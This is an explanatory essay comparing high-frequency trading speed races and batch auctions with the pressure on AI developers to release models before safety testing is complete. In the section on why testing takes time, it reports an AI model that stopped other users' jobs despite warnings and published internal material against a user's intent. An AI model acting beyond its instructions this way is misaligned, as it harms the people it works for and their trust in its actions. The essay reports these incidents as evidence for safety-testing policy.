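# Market design against the pressure to deploy AI before it is safety-tested

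## Speed races, AI releases and safety testing: the background

Market design is the branch of economics concerned with choosing the rules by which a market allocates things. Economists have applied it to stock trading, where firms pay a great deal to act a few millionths of a second before their rivals, and where exchanges and regulators have tried several rules that make so small a lead less valuable. Companies that build artificial intelligence also compete to be early, as do the businesses that buy from them, which raises the worry that a new system will go into use before anyone has finished checking it for dangers. Whether similar rules could make haste less valuable in AI depends on how alike the two contests are.

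### What an exchange does, and what market design can change

A stock exchange, now mostly a set of computers, brings together people who want to buy a share and people who want to sell it. Buyers and sellers send in orders (to buy a hundred shares at no more than $50 each, say), and the exchange needs a rule for deciding which orders trade with each other and at what price. When two buyers want the same hundred shares at the same price, exchanges usually give them to the buyer whose order arrived first. This is probably fair for people standing at a counter, but between computers, a lead too short for any human to notice can decide who gets the trade. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, called the resulting contest for speed "a symptom of flawed market design" and proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then handle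 them all together.

Their complaint is about the rule, which rewards a trading firm for buying a faster cable. Scolding the firm would change little, but a different rule would give it less reason to want the cable.

Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, dates market design as a field from 1994, when the US Federal Communications Commission held its first auction of radio spectrum. Economists then redesigned how newly qualified American doctors find their first jobs, how Boston and New York City assign children to schools, and how kidney patients in New England with a willing but incompatible donor can swap donors with each other. A "market" here means any arrangement in which rules decide who gets what, even if nobody buys anything, as with school places and kidneys in these schemes. Sönmez advises working out what an institution is for, finding the cause of its failure, and repairing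 only that part. One of his examples is batch auctions for trading. His advice is harder to follow for AI, because nobody set up the competition between AI companies for a purpose and no single operator controls its rules.

A competitor's own judgment may also go wrong because of what economists call *externalities*, the costs or benefits that a decision brings to people who had no part in making it. Factory smoke is the usual example. When one trading firm gets faster, every other firm becomes slower by comparison and loses trades, and the first firm doesn't count that loss when it decides what to spend. With AI the possible harm is larger. If criminals use a new model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage, unless a court makes the company that built the model pay for it. Externalities can also be beneficial. If researchers with early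 access find a drug sooner, patients who never paid the AI company gain. The company counts neither effect in full, so its profit is a poor guide to whether it is releasing too early or too late.

### From training to general release

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A *developer* is a company that trains and releases such models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An *adopter* is a firm that uses a developer's model in its own business, such as a bank that uses one to answer its customers.

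Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, and in post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant that behaves roughly as intended. Developers save "snapshots" of the model throughout training and test many of them, so there is no single moment when the model is finished. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process into research, where the developer confines the model to a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment); internal deployment, where staff use it under close monitoring; and external deployment, where safeguards have to withstand misuse at scale.

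Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a long document reporting on the model and its tests, gives a dated account of the model's testing and limited release. Early signs in training suggested a large jump in ability, so Anthropic held back the first usable version for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. It had never done this before. The wider staff got access on February 24, 2026. On April 7, Anthropic published the card and said it would not offer the model to the public, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. A small number of partners that maintain important software got access for defensive work only.

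Anthropic released a model in the same class to the general public nine weeks later. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to everybody, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to an older model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes the same split. A model may therefore have no single release date. Mythos Preview had one for staff, another for partners and, by Anthropic's decision, none for the general public.

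*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists safety checks during training, before deployment and after it. Checks before deployment inform the conditions of release and the design of safeguards as well as the decision to release, according to *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Developers have recently begun to discuss checking earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that risks now emerge during development itself.

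A *tested model* is a model that has completed a stated set of safety tests before the use in question begins. On February 24, Mythos Preview had passed a day's worth of checks meant for use by staff, which made it a tested model for that use, though in a rather thin sense. It was still untested for release to the public.

### What the tests look for and why they take time

Developers mostly test for the worst things a model might do or help somebody do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four areas: attacks on computer systems; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The harms it covers are on the order of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model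 if the risk that remains after safeguards is too high. For manipulation, though, the company thinks monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it, so delaying release might not help much with that risk.

Automated evaluations are quick. They give the model set tasks and score the results, and a developer can run them on snapshot after snapshot. Tests that need people are slower. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. In an uplift trial, testers give people the model and measure how much better they do at a task than they could with other tools. In one such trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had biology PhD graduates try to construct catastrophic scenarios. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Because these tests take longer, Anthropic ran its red-teaming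 and uplift trials on an earlier snapshot, and relied on automated scores to argue that it was close enough to the later one. That seems reasonable, but it means the slowest tests examined a slightly different model.

Developers can shorten safety testing somewhat by paying more people to work on it at once. Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) took "many hundreds of hours of expert time", and twenty people working full-time put in 800 hours in a week.

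Safety testing is harder to speed up when the results are ambiguous. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might have reached the company's Critical level of ability in cyberattack, but had to gather more evidence and run further evaluations before concluding, in *Path to Astra*, that it had. OpenAI also treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may bring out more ability later. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A high score isn't conclusive either, because the automated tests measure proxies. The company uses expert red-teaming and outside evaluations to check them.

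Outside evaluations take time to set up. OpenAI has begun to let four groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) work inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover the scope of the work, a secure place to do it and what happens in a dispute, all of which have to be settled before testing can start.

The delay that is hardest to shorten comes from not knowing what to test for. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, they ran into a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped every user's similar jobs as well, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's intent. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know the level of risk when it first gave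 staff the model. Its automated audits had trouble imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents arose. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience a few months later with a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so the company paused access and built new evaluations based on them. If these two cases are typical, part of the useful delay before release is time in restricted, closely watched use, since a developer learns little from a model that nobody is using.

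### Releasing and adopting are separate decisions

A developer decides for everyone who will get access to a model, while an adopter decides only for its own business. But the adopter knows things the developer does not, such as what it will connect the model to and who will suffer if the model makes a mistake. Anthropic judged the risks of Mythos Preview manageable but still urged its partners not to deploy the model where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse. A model that was tested for release may still be untested for the job that a particular hospital or bank gives it. Conversely, a careful adopter can spend months on trials of a model whose developer rushed.

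Developers are also the first to use their own models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 helped the company's engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations before it went on sale in November 2026. A rule that covered only public release would not remove this head start.

### Fast, first and untested

People who worry about an "AI race" often conflate going *fast*, going *first* and going *untested*. A developer goes fast if it deploys a model soon after training it, first if it deploys before a rival does, and untested if it deploys before the model has completed the stated tests.

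Suppose developers A and B finish training on the same day, and the stated tests take a team of ordinary size six weeks. A hires extra testers, completes every test in three weeks and releases first. B panics at the news and releases the next morning with half its tests undone. Suppose instead that both skip the tests and release together on day one. Neither is first, but the public faces two untested models, rather than one that was half tested. A rule that counted the releases as a tie would not, by itself, have reduced the danger.

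It is at least possible to release a model quickly without skipping safety tests. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". As a result, the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though on average they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions. On the company's account, it accepted a slightly worse product so that it could release sooner. Developers largely choose their own tests, so an outsider might well ask whether these were the right ones, but that is an objection to the testing rather than to the speed of release.

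The trading rules work on the second of the three. They shrink the *reward for being first*, which is the extra profit from acting before a rival rather than at the same time. In AI, they would help only to the extent that companies cut tests short to be first, and companies may have other reasons. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that there is far more money in moving quickly than in holding back for safety, but speed can be profitable for reasons that have little to do with rivals. Even without competitors, a company with investors to satisfy wants revenue sooner, and a company might skip tests just to save money.

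### A microsecond and a month

The case for a timing rule on an exchange starts from the premise that a microsecond (a millionth of a second) has almost no social value. If a share price reflects news one microsecond sooner, nobody outside the trading firms can use the difference. The exact length of the delay also matters little to anyone else. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) used one second as their example of an interval between auctions in an early draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, and a tenth of a second in the version published two years later. An ordinary saver would not notice that tenfold difference, but a tenfold difference in the delay to an AI release, such as ten months instead of one, would be easy to notice.

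A month is about 2.6 trillion microseconds, and a month of access to a better model may be worth a great deal. Anthropic credits its Mythos-class models with helping defenders secure important software and speeding up the development of new therapeutics. Anthropic sells these models, so the size of the benefit is open to doubt, but there is very likely some. New models also arrive quickly. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, its successor twelve weeks later, and the next model ten weeks after that, so a month is between a third and a half of the time between releases.

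A rough inequality shows what the comparison with trading has to establish. Let *V* be what society loses by getting a model later, *H* the harm that testing during the delay prevents, and *R* the money that competitors no longer waste on racing each other. The delay is worth having if

*H* + *R* > *V*.

On an exchange, *V* is so close to zero that *R* is enough to support the argument by itself. In AI, *V* may be large, and *R* is less clear because developers' spending on racing also produces better models, whereas a faster cable provides little except speed. The argument for AI therefore depends mostly on *H*, which is zero if nobody uses the delay to test the model or fix the problems found.

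The order of arrival can matter to society in AI, whereas on an exchange society has little stake in which of two trading firms is first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders before everyone else so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before such abilities became widely available to attackers. A rule giving everyone access on the same day would have eliminated that head start.

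## How continuous trading rewards being first

Most stock exchanges use a first-come, first-served system that economists call a *continuous order book*, which handles orders one at a time throughout the day. A new order trades at once if somebody has already offered an acceptable price. Otherwise it waits until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell the same share and earn the gap between their two prices, the *bid-ask spread*. An ordinary investor pays half of that gap on each trade to avoid waiting.

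### One race, step by step

Suppose a fund tracking the S&P 500 index is worth $100 a share. A market maker offers to buy 100 shares at $99.98 and to sell 100 at $100.02. Then the price of S&P 500 futures (contracts on the future level of the index) jumps in Chicago. Every serious trading firm watches that price, and their computers all calculate that the fund is now worth $100.10.

The market maker's offer to sell is now eight cents a share too low, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it. Four rivals send orders to buy at $100.02. All five messages arrive within a few millionths of a second, and the exchange has to process them one at a time. If the cancellation is first, the rivals get nothing. If a purchase order is first, that firm gets 100 shares for $8 less than they are worth, the market maker loses $8, and the other three rivals get nothing.

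This is called *latency arbitrage*, or *sniping*, which means trading against a quote that public news has just made out of date, before its owner can cancel it. (Latency is the delay between an event and a firm's response to it.) Being first is worth the full $8, since a firm that comes second earns nothing.

In older theories of trading, people profit at a market maker's expense because they have private information, such as early word of a merger. Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in 2015 that public information can also create such profits, because the exchange treats time as continuous and processes messages one at a time. If a market maker and four other firms have identical computers and receive the same news at the same instant, the market maker tries to cancel its offer to sell at the old price while the other four try to buy at that price. The exchange still has to process one message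 first, and when all five firms are equally fast, the market maker loses four times in five.

Usually, when something is on sale for less than it is worth, buyers bid against each other until the bargain disappears. Here they can't. The old offer fixes the price at $100.02, and a rival who would happily pay $100.09 gains nothing by offering it, because the shares go to whichever order came first. The firms therefore compete on time. (A batch auction would make them compete on price again.)

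Two years earlier, Mannix (2013) had instead blamed uneven information in *Races, Rushes, and Runs*. He argued that news reaches some traders slightly before others, and firms pay to be among the early ones. If so, releasing news to everyone at once should solve the problem. On Budish and colleagues' view it would not, because the exchange would still have to process one trader's order first. Real markets probably have both problems, but the one Budish and colleagues describe is harder to remove.

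### What fixes the spread, and what fixes the spending

Budish and colleagues turned this story into a small model. Investors arrive at random for reasons of their own, and *I* of them trade each hour. The spread is *s*, so each investor pays *s*/2. Public news also arrives at random, and when it moves the value of the share by more than *s*/2, the market maker's quote is worth sniping. The hourly prize, *P*(*s*), is the number of such moves in an hour times the average amount by which they exceed *s*/2. Each of the *N* fast firms pays *c* an hour to be fast.

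One of the fast firms makes the market and the others snipe. The market maker collects *I* × *s*/2 from investors, loses the race (*N* − 1)/*N* of the time, and pays for its speed. Its hourly profit is

*I* × *s*/2 − *P*(*s*) × (*N* − 1)/*N* − *c*.

A sniper wins one race in *N*, so its hourly profit is

*P*(*s*)/*N* − *c*.

Any fast firm can do either job, so the two must pay equally well. Setting one profit equal to the other gives the condition that fixes the spread:

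*I* × *s*/2 = *P*(*s*).

New firms also keep joining until there is no profit left in it, which fixes the total spending on speed:

*N* × *c* = *P*(*s*).

Suppose 1,000 investors an hour each trade 100 shares, and news moves the value by ten cents 250 times an hour. If half the spread is two cents, as in the race above, each investor pays $2, and together they pay $2,000 an hour. Each snipe is worth $8, so 250 of them also come to $2,000, and the first condition holds. If half the spread were one cent, investors would pay $1,000 while sniping would bring in $2,250. Nobody would want to be the market maker, and the spread would widen. At three cents, investors would pay $3,000 while sniping would bring in $1,750, and somebody would undercut the market maker.

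Now suppose speed costs each firm $400 an hour, and the market has room for one market maker and four snipers. Each sniper wins a fifth of the races, which earns it $400, and spends that on speed. The market maker collects $2,000, loses $1,600 to the snipers, and spends the remaining $400 on speed too. No trading firm makes a profit. Investors pay $2,000 an hour, all of which is spent on cables, computers and engineers.

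If the cost of speed halves, ten firms join the race instead of five, and together they still spend $2,000. If instead somebody lays a faster cable, the first firm to rent it wins every race until its rivals rent it too. Each firm then goes back to winning one race in five, though the races finish sooner. The spread stays the same in both cases, because neither the number of fast firms (*N*) nor the cost of speed (*c*) appears in the condition that determines it. The size of the prize depends on how often news moves the price and on how many investors there are to pay for the market maker's losses. It doesn't depend on how fast the fast firms are, provided that they are about equally fast.

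Budish and colleagues give the example of a cable that Spread Networks finished in 2010. It ran in a nearly straight line between New York and Chicago, cost an estimated $300 million, and cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) still describes the race for speed as a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off, with investors paying through the spread.

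The model omits privately informed traders and all of market makers' costs other than sniping, so without sniping its spread would shrink to zero. Nobody expects that of a real market, where the share of the spread that comes from sniping has to be measured from data.

### Two prices for the same index

Budish and colleagues used data from the two markets in the example: S&P 500 futures in Chicago, and the largest fund that tracks the same index, which trades on exchanges around New York. The two prices should rise and fall together, and over an hour or a minute they do, with a correlation close to 1. But in 2011, the correlation was only about 0.1 over intervals of ten milliseconds, and below 0.01 over one millisecond. It was so low because when one price jumps, the other takes a few milliseconds to follow. During that delay, a fast firm can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive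 one.

The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, so a firm that was easily fast enough at the start of the period would have been far too slow by the end. The median profit stayed at around 0.08 index points per contract, which is $4 on a futures contract that pays $50 a point. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility, and peaked around the financial crisis of 2008. Over the whole period there were about 800 a day, worth roughly $75 million a year.

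The time available fell but the profit per trade did not, as the model predicts. If competition had been shrinking the prize, both should have fallen. This evidence covers only one pair of instruments over seven years, though, and cryptocurrency markets seem to work differently. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracked a form of arbitrage that requires two or more trades in quick succession. On Binance, a large crypto exchange, the typical gap between the first and second trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10, but the profit from each sequence was falling too. Whether the prize survives competition therefore has to be checked in each market.

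### Finding the losers

A single pair of instruments is little guide to the size of the problem across a whole market. The market-wide problem was hard to measure because ordinary trading records contain only the winners of each race. When a sniper's order comes second or a cancellation arrives too late, it fails and leaves no mark on the order book, so the race looks like any other trade.

The exchange's own computers do keep the failed messages, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get them from the London Stock Exchange. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), two of whom worked for the regulator, analysed them in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022. The roughly 2.2 billion messages covered 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The researchers counted a race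 whenever at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the second message came too soon after the first to be a reaction to it. That meant a gap of about 200 microseconds on average and never more than 500.

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found an average of 537 races between traders a day for each share in the FTSE 100 (the hundred largest companies), or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, there would have been fewer than four a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first but was delayed by a slightly slower piece of the exchange's equipment. The races in an average share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day and accounted for 22% of the day's trading by value.

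Six firms had 82% of the wins and 87% of the defeats, which is consistent with closely matched firms competing in races decided partly by luck. The example above is misleading in one respect, because in most real races the owner of the quote doesn't try to cancel. An average race had about three attempts to trade and 0.4 attempts to cancel, and slower firms outside the top six had supplied 58% of what the winners took. This is still consistent with the theory, because a slow market maker in the example would collect $2,000 from investors, lose it all to snipers and spend nothing on speed, leaving it as well off as a fast one.

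Races were worth only about £2 on average, and the winner lost money within a second in roughly a fifth of them. But there were about 71,000 races a day across the 350 companies. Aquilina and colleagues put their total value at 0.42 basis points of everything traded (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent), or £41,900 on every £1 billion. Firms whose quotes traded in a race lost about 1.8 basis points on those trades, while outside races they gained about 0.2. Fast and slow firms lost nearly the same amount.

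From these figures they estimated that a market design without sniping would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They divided the profits from races by what market makers earn from the spread on all other trades. This method assumes that competition would make market makers pass on the whole saving. The result also depends heavily on what counts as "the same time". The saving is 7% with a window of 50 microseconds and 42% with a window of 3 milliseconds. Scaling up by trading volume, they estimated that races in shares are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

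Aquilina and colleagues' $5 billion measures what the winners gain. They did not measure what firms spend on speed, so the amount wasted may be different. In the model the two are equal because new firms keep joining until no profit is left. That is doubtful when six firms win four races in five, and some of the money is probably ordinary profit. Such profit is a transfer from investors to trading firms, which may be unfair but doesn't use up resources. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) examines a scheme based on this difference, in which a blockchain platform sells priority to the highest bidder, so traders pay the platform to be first instead of paying for equipment.

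Mannix makes the same distinction using fishing as an example. When regulators kept the season short to protect the stock, crews bought bigger and faster boats that they could use for only a couple of weeks a year. When regulators then restricted the gear, crews spent the money on something else. He thinks the problem with such a race is that nobody makes a profit, because the competitors spend it all on trying to get there first.

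### Is fast trading worth its cost?

Kirsten Wegner, head of a US lobby group for high-frequency traders, said in the news report *Ultrafast Trading Costs Stock Investors Nearly $5 Billion a Year, Study Says* that automated trading had cut investors' costs significantly and that the London study ignored those savings. Computers have indeed made trading much cheaper, as Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge. They add that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds. Investors benefit when a market maker updates its prices by computer instead of by hand, but they hardly benefit when that computer becomes a few microseconds faster.

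The London data give limited support to a more careful version of the argument, that sniping profits help pay for market making and so return some of the money to investors. Two of the top six firms supplied 31% of the liquidity that others took in races. The other four won 54% of all races but supplied only 11% of the liquidity, so most of the winnings went to firms that supplied comparatively little, at least in races.

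Mannix answers the claim that faster trading keeps prices accurate by arguing that traders have confused speed with efficiency. Markets can always go a bit faster at some cost, so he reasons that the best speed must be finite. In his view, spending money "to learn in a microsecond what everyone will know, for free, in a millisecond" provides no service.

Sniping adds about 53 pence to the cost of a £10,000 trade made outside a race. Aquilina and colleagues accept that ordinary households needn't worry about this when they save for retirement, but think it matters for large investors, who trade so much that a 17% saving would be substantial. That seems right, and it means the case against this race has always rested on a small cost per trade, added up over a very large volume of trading.

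FIA EPTA (2020), an association of European trading firms, made seven complaints about the study, including its definition of latency arbitrage, the age of its data, its method of calculating profits and its extrapolation from London to the whole world. The study had already tested many variations of the definition, and *Addendum to Occasional Paper 50* reports further analyses run after feedback from academics and the industry. Some doubt about the definition remains reasonable, because in about 12% of races the price had just moved in a way that suggests firms were chasing an attractive new order rather than trading against an outdated one.

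The strongest complaint is about the worldwide figure, which is based on nine weeks at one exchange. The authors warn that it ignores differences between countries' markets. They wanted other researchers to repeat the study elsewhere, but data on failed messages are still hard to get. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), which looks at futures trading in Chicago, treats races as the leading explanation for why so many orders arrive within microseconds of each other. It can't confirm this because the exchange's public data leave out failed attempts. So the evidence that races are common in London is very good, the 17% is a decent estimate with a wide range, and the $5 billion is closer to an educated guess.

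### What made this race wasteful

Plenty of races are useful. Two drug companies hurrying towards the same cure may waste some effort on duplicate work, but patients get the cure earlier. The race to snipe had a particular combination of features, and a contest that lacks some of them may not be worth slowing down:

1. The winner takes everything. A firm that arrives five microseconds late gets nothing at all, so even a tiny lead is worth paying for.
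2. The winner contributes nothing new. All the contestants are reacting to the same public news, and the prize is somebody else's loss.
3. Contestants can compete only on time. The stale quote fixes the price, and nobody can win by offering a better deal or doing a better job.
4. More competition makes the race faster without making the prize smaller. The evidence for this is good for S&P 500 futures and the matching fund, and weaker for cryptocurrencies.
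5. Nobody outside the race is better off when the whole field speeds up.
6. The things that contestants buy in order to be faster have little other use. A straighter cable to Chicago is mostly good for getting to Chicago sooner.
7. No contestant can afford to slow down alone, and people outside the race, in this case investors, pay for much of it.

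## Batch auctions: treating close arrivals as ties

In a batch auction, the exchange collects all the orders that arrive in a short interval and fills them together at one price. Orders that arrive close together usually count as a tie, so being slightly faster loses most of its value and traders can compete on price.

### How one auction works

Budish (2015) set out the rules for batch auctions in *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate* (HFT is high-frequency trading). The exchange divides the day into intervals of, say, 100 milliseconds. During an interval, traders can send, change or withdraw orders without anyone else seeing. When the interval ends, the exchange totals the shares people want to buy and sell at each price, finds the price at which the two totals meet, and makes every trade at that price. It then publishes the remaining orders, which carry over to the next interval.

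Budish keeps the orders sealed to prevent gaming. Otherwise, a trader could show a large order to mislead the others and withdraw it just before the auction ends.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives a small example. Buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 Taiwan dollars, and more at 9.99 or less. Sellers offer 50 shares at 10.00, and more at 10.01 and above. Buyers and sellers can agree only at 10.00, so 20 shares change hands at that price and 30 remain for sale.

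The exchange still has to decide which sellers get to sell those 20 shares. Under Budish's rules, orders left over from earlier intervals go first, and orders from the same interval share the trade in proportion to their size. If two sellers had each offered 25 shares during this interval, each would sell 10, no matter who arrived first.

For most shares, nothing happens in most 100-millisecond intervals. If one small investor wants to buy during an interval, that investor pays the lowest asking price, as in a continuous order book. The two designs differ mainly when news breaks and many computers respond at once.

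### The same race in a batch

In the earlier race, a market maker offers 100 shares of an index fund at $100.02, news makes them worth $100.10 each, and four rivals try to buy before the market maker can cancel. Now suppose the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, and the news arrives 60 milliseconds before the next one.

All five messages reach the exchange in time. One is the market maker's cancellation, so the old offer is gone before the auction takes place and there is nothing to snipe, even if the cancellation arrived last.

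Suppose instead that the market maker's computer has crashed, so the old offer still stands. All four rivals want the shares. A bid of $100.02 will lose to one of $100.05, which will lose to one of $100.08, and so on until the bids are within a cent of $100.10. Because the rivals compete on price, the market maker sells for nearly what the shares are worth and loses a dollar at most. That dollar is also the most the rivals can gain between them, so they have little reason to spend money on cables.

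With no sniping losses to recover, a market maker can quote a narrower spread. Budish adds that batches also help the exchange by giving its computer time to catch up on messages. A computer that handles messages one at a time can fall behind when many arrive at once, and on October 15, 2014, even a state-of-the-art system had a backlog of 65 milliseconds.

### How long the interval has to be

Batching reduces the advantage of speed but doesn't remove it entirely. Suppose each interval lasts *L*, and one firm's response to any piece of news reaches the exchange *d* before another's. If both responses arrive in the same interval, they tie. The faster firm's lead matters only if an interval ends between the two arrivals.

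To keep the arithmetic simple, let the faster firm respond instantly, so that the slower one responds after a delay of *d*. The slower firm then misses the auction only when the news breaks in the last *d* of the interval. (If both firms were slower, the dangerous stretch would come earlier, but it would be just as long.) News is equally likely to break at any moment, so the share of news for which the lead matters is

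*d*/*L*,

or all of it if *d* is longer than *L*.

With a lead of 0.1 milliseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, the share is 0.1/100, or one piece of news in a thousand. With a lead of 1 millisecond and an interval of 2 milliseconds, it is one in two, so the batch auction only halves the advantage.

In the earlier example, news moves the price 250 times an hour, each snipe earns $8, and speed costs a firm $400 an hour. If one firm rents a cable that makes it faster than everyone else, including the market maker, it wins every race in a continuous order book and collects $2,000 an hour until its rivals catch up. With batch auctions, a lead of 0.1 milliseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds let it snipe about once every four hours. It then collects an average of $2 an hour, far less than the cable costs. With a lead of 1 millisecond and an interval of 2, it collects $1,000 an hour,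 still well above the cost of the cable.

The cable stops being worth its cost when 2,000 × *d*/*L* falls below 400, so here the interval has to be more than five times the lead. More generally, if the hourly prize is *P* and speed costs *c* an hour, the interval needs to satisfy

*L* > *d* × *P*/*c*.

This is a worst case because it assumes a single firm in the lead. If two firms share the lead, both get into the auction and bid the price of the old offer up to about what the shares are worth.

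*Libra* (Mavroudis and Melton, 2019) assumes that delays differ by at most 1 millisecond between traders whose computers sit in the exchange's own data centre. It also cites an estimate that these traders are 100 to 200 milliseconds ahead of traders elsewhere, particularly those far away. If auctions run every 100 milliseconds, a 1-millisecond lead matters for one piece of news in a hundred, but a trader who is 150 milliseconds behind always misses the first auction. Auctions at that interval would put traders in the data centre level with each other but leave distant traders as late as before.

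The interval therefore has to be long relative to the leads it should neutralise. On an exchange that is still shorter than a blink, but for AI developers with leads of weeks it could be months.

### Taiwan tries batches, then drops them

The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran batch auctions all day until March 2020, and was the only major exchange to do so, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. Its auctions were much slower than the ones Budish proposed. Between 2010 and 2014, the exchange cut the interval in four steps, from 25 seconds to 5. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that these cuts improved the market overall. The cuts also gave up very little protection against sniping, since even in a five-second interval a 1-millisecond lead matters for only one piece of news in 5,000.

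On March 23, 2020, the exchange switched to a continuous order book after about a decade of preparation. It expected trading to become more efficient and wanted to give traders more information before they traded (Taipei Times, 2020). The switch came just after a two-week sell-off had wiped $340 billion off Taiwanese shares, and the pandemic makes any simple before-and-after comparison unreliable.

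Indriawan and colleagues dealt with this by using South Korea, which had a similar experience of the pandemic that spring, as a comparison. They matched each of the 100 largest companies on the Taiwanese exchange with a Korean company of similar size, trading volume and volatility. They compared November 2019 through January 2020 with May through July 2020, leaving out the worst months in between, and measured how much more the Taiwanese shares had changed than the Korean ones.

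| What changed in Taiwan, relative to Korea | Change |
|---|---|
| Market makers' losses from prices moving against them just after a trade | +36.4% |
| Market makers' other costs and profits | −10.9% |
| Cost of trading for those who want to trade at once | +5.1% |
| Number of shares on offer at the best prices | −3.4% |
| Trading volume | +5.8% |
| Volatility | +5.4% |

Market makers lost more to traders who were faster or better informed, as the theory of sniping predicts. They also saved some money, perhaps because they could now adjust their holdings at any moment instead of once every five seconds. In the most heavily traded third of the shares, the extra losses exceeded the savings and trading became more expensive. In the least traded third, the losses and savings cancelled out.

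The 5.1% rise in the cost of trading is less reliable than it looks. That cost is the sum of the two components above it in the table, which averaged 4.66 and 17.73 basis points before the switch. A 36.4% rise in the smaller one adds 1.7 basis points and a 10.9% fall in the larger one subtracts 1.9, so trading should have become slightly cheaper. The raw averages for Taiwan do show a rise of about 5%, but they don't account for Korea. The mismatch probably comes from how the researchers converted their estimates into percentages. The increase in market makers' losses, by contrast, appeared in every period the researchers tried.

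Indriawan and colleagues had no record of failed messages, so they could only infer that sniping caused the losses. Taiwan's tax on sales complicates that inference, because sellers pay 30 basis points of the value of each sale (market makers pay 15) and the $8 snipe in the example is worth only about 8 basis points. Many small snipes that are profitable in London would lose money in Taipei, so the same switch in an untaxed market might do more damage.

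Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports nearly the opposite result. In its analysis, order book depth more than doubled after the switch, rising four- to fivefold for the most liquid shares, and spreads fell. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a stake in the answer. Some of the disagreement may also come from how each analysis defines depth, and from the comparison with Korea.

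Smaller companies seem to have fared differently. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, *Frequent Batch Auctions vs. Continuous Trading* (Lee, Riccò and Wang, 2026) found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, were priced more accurately and rose in price. For large companies, accuracy improved only marginally. Faster traders captured more of the gains, while individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

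The exchange itself did well. The Taiwan Monthly, its own publication, celebrated the new system and reported that average daily trading in 2020 passed NT$200 billion for the first time. The comparison with Korea suggests that the switch accounts for only a modest part of the increase, but exchanges earn fees on volume, so they have one reason to prefer continuous trading.

### Europe's borrowed prices

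European exchanges run auctions much closer to the length Budish had in mind. The *Final Report Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019), from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, describes auctions of about 100 milliseconds that run alongside continuous trading. They start when an order arrives or when the exchange finds a possible match, rather than at fixed times.

These auctions grew from about 0.5% of trading on EU venues in January 2018 to 2.4% that August, then settled at around 1.7%. Much of the growth came after regulators suspended some "dark" trading, in which buyers and sellers hide their orders before the trade, and traders needed another way to trade. Many of the firms that wrote to ESMA also liked the auctions for limiting the influence of high-frequency traders.

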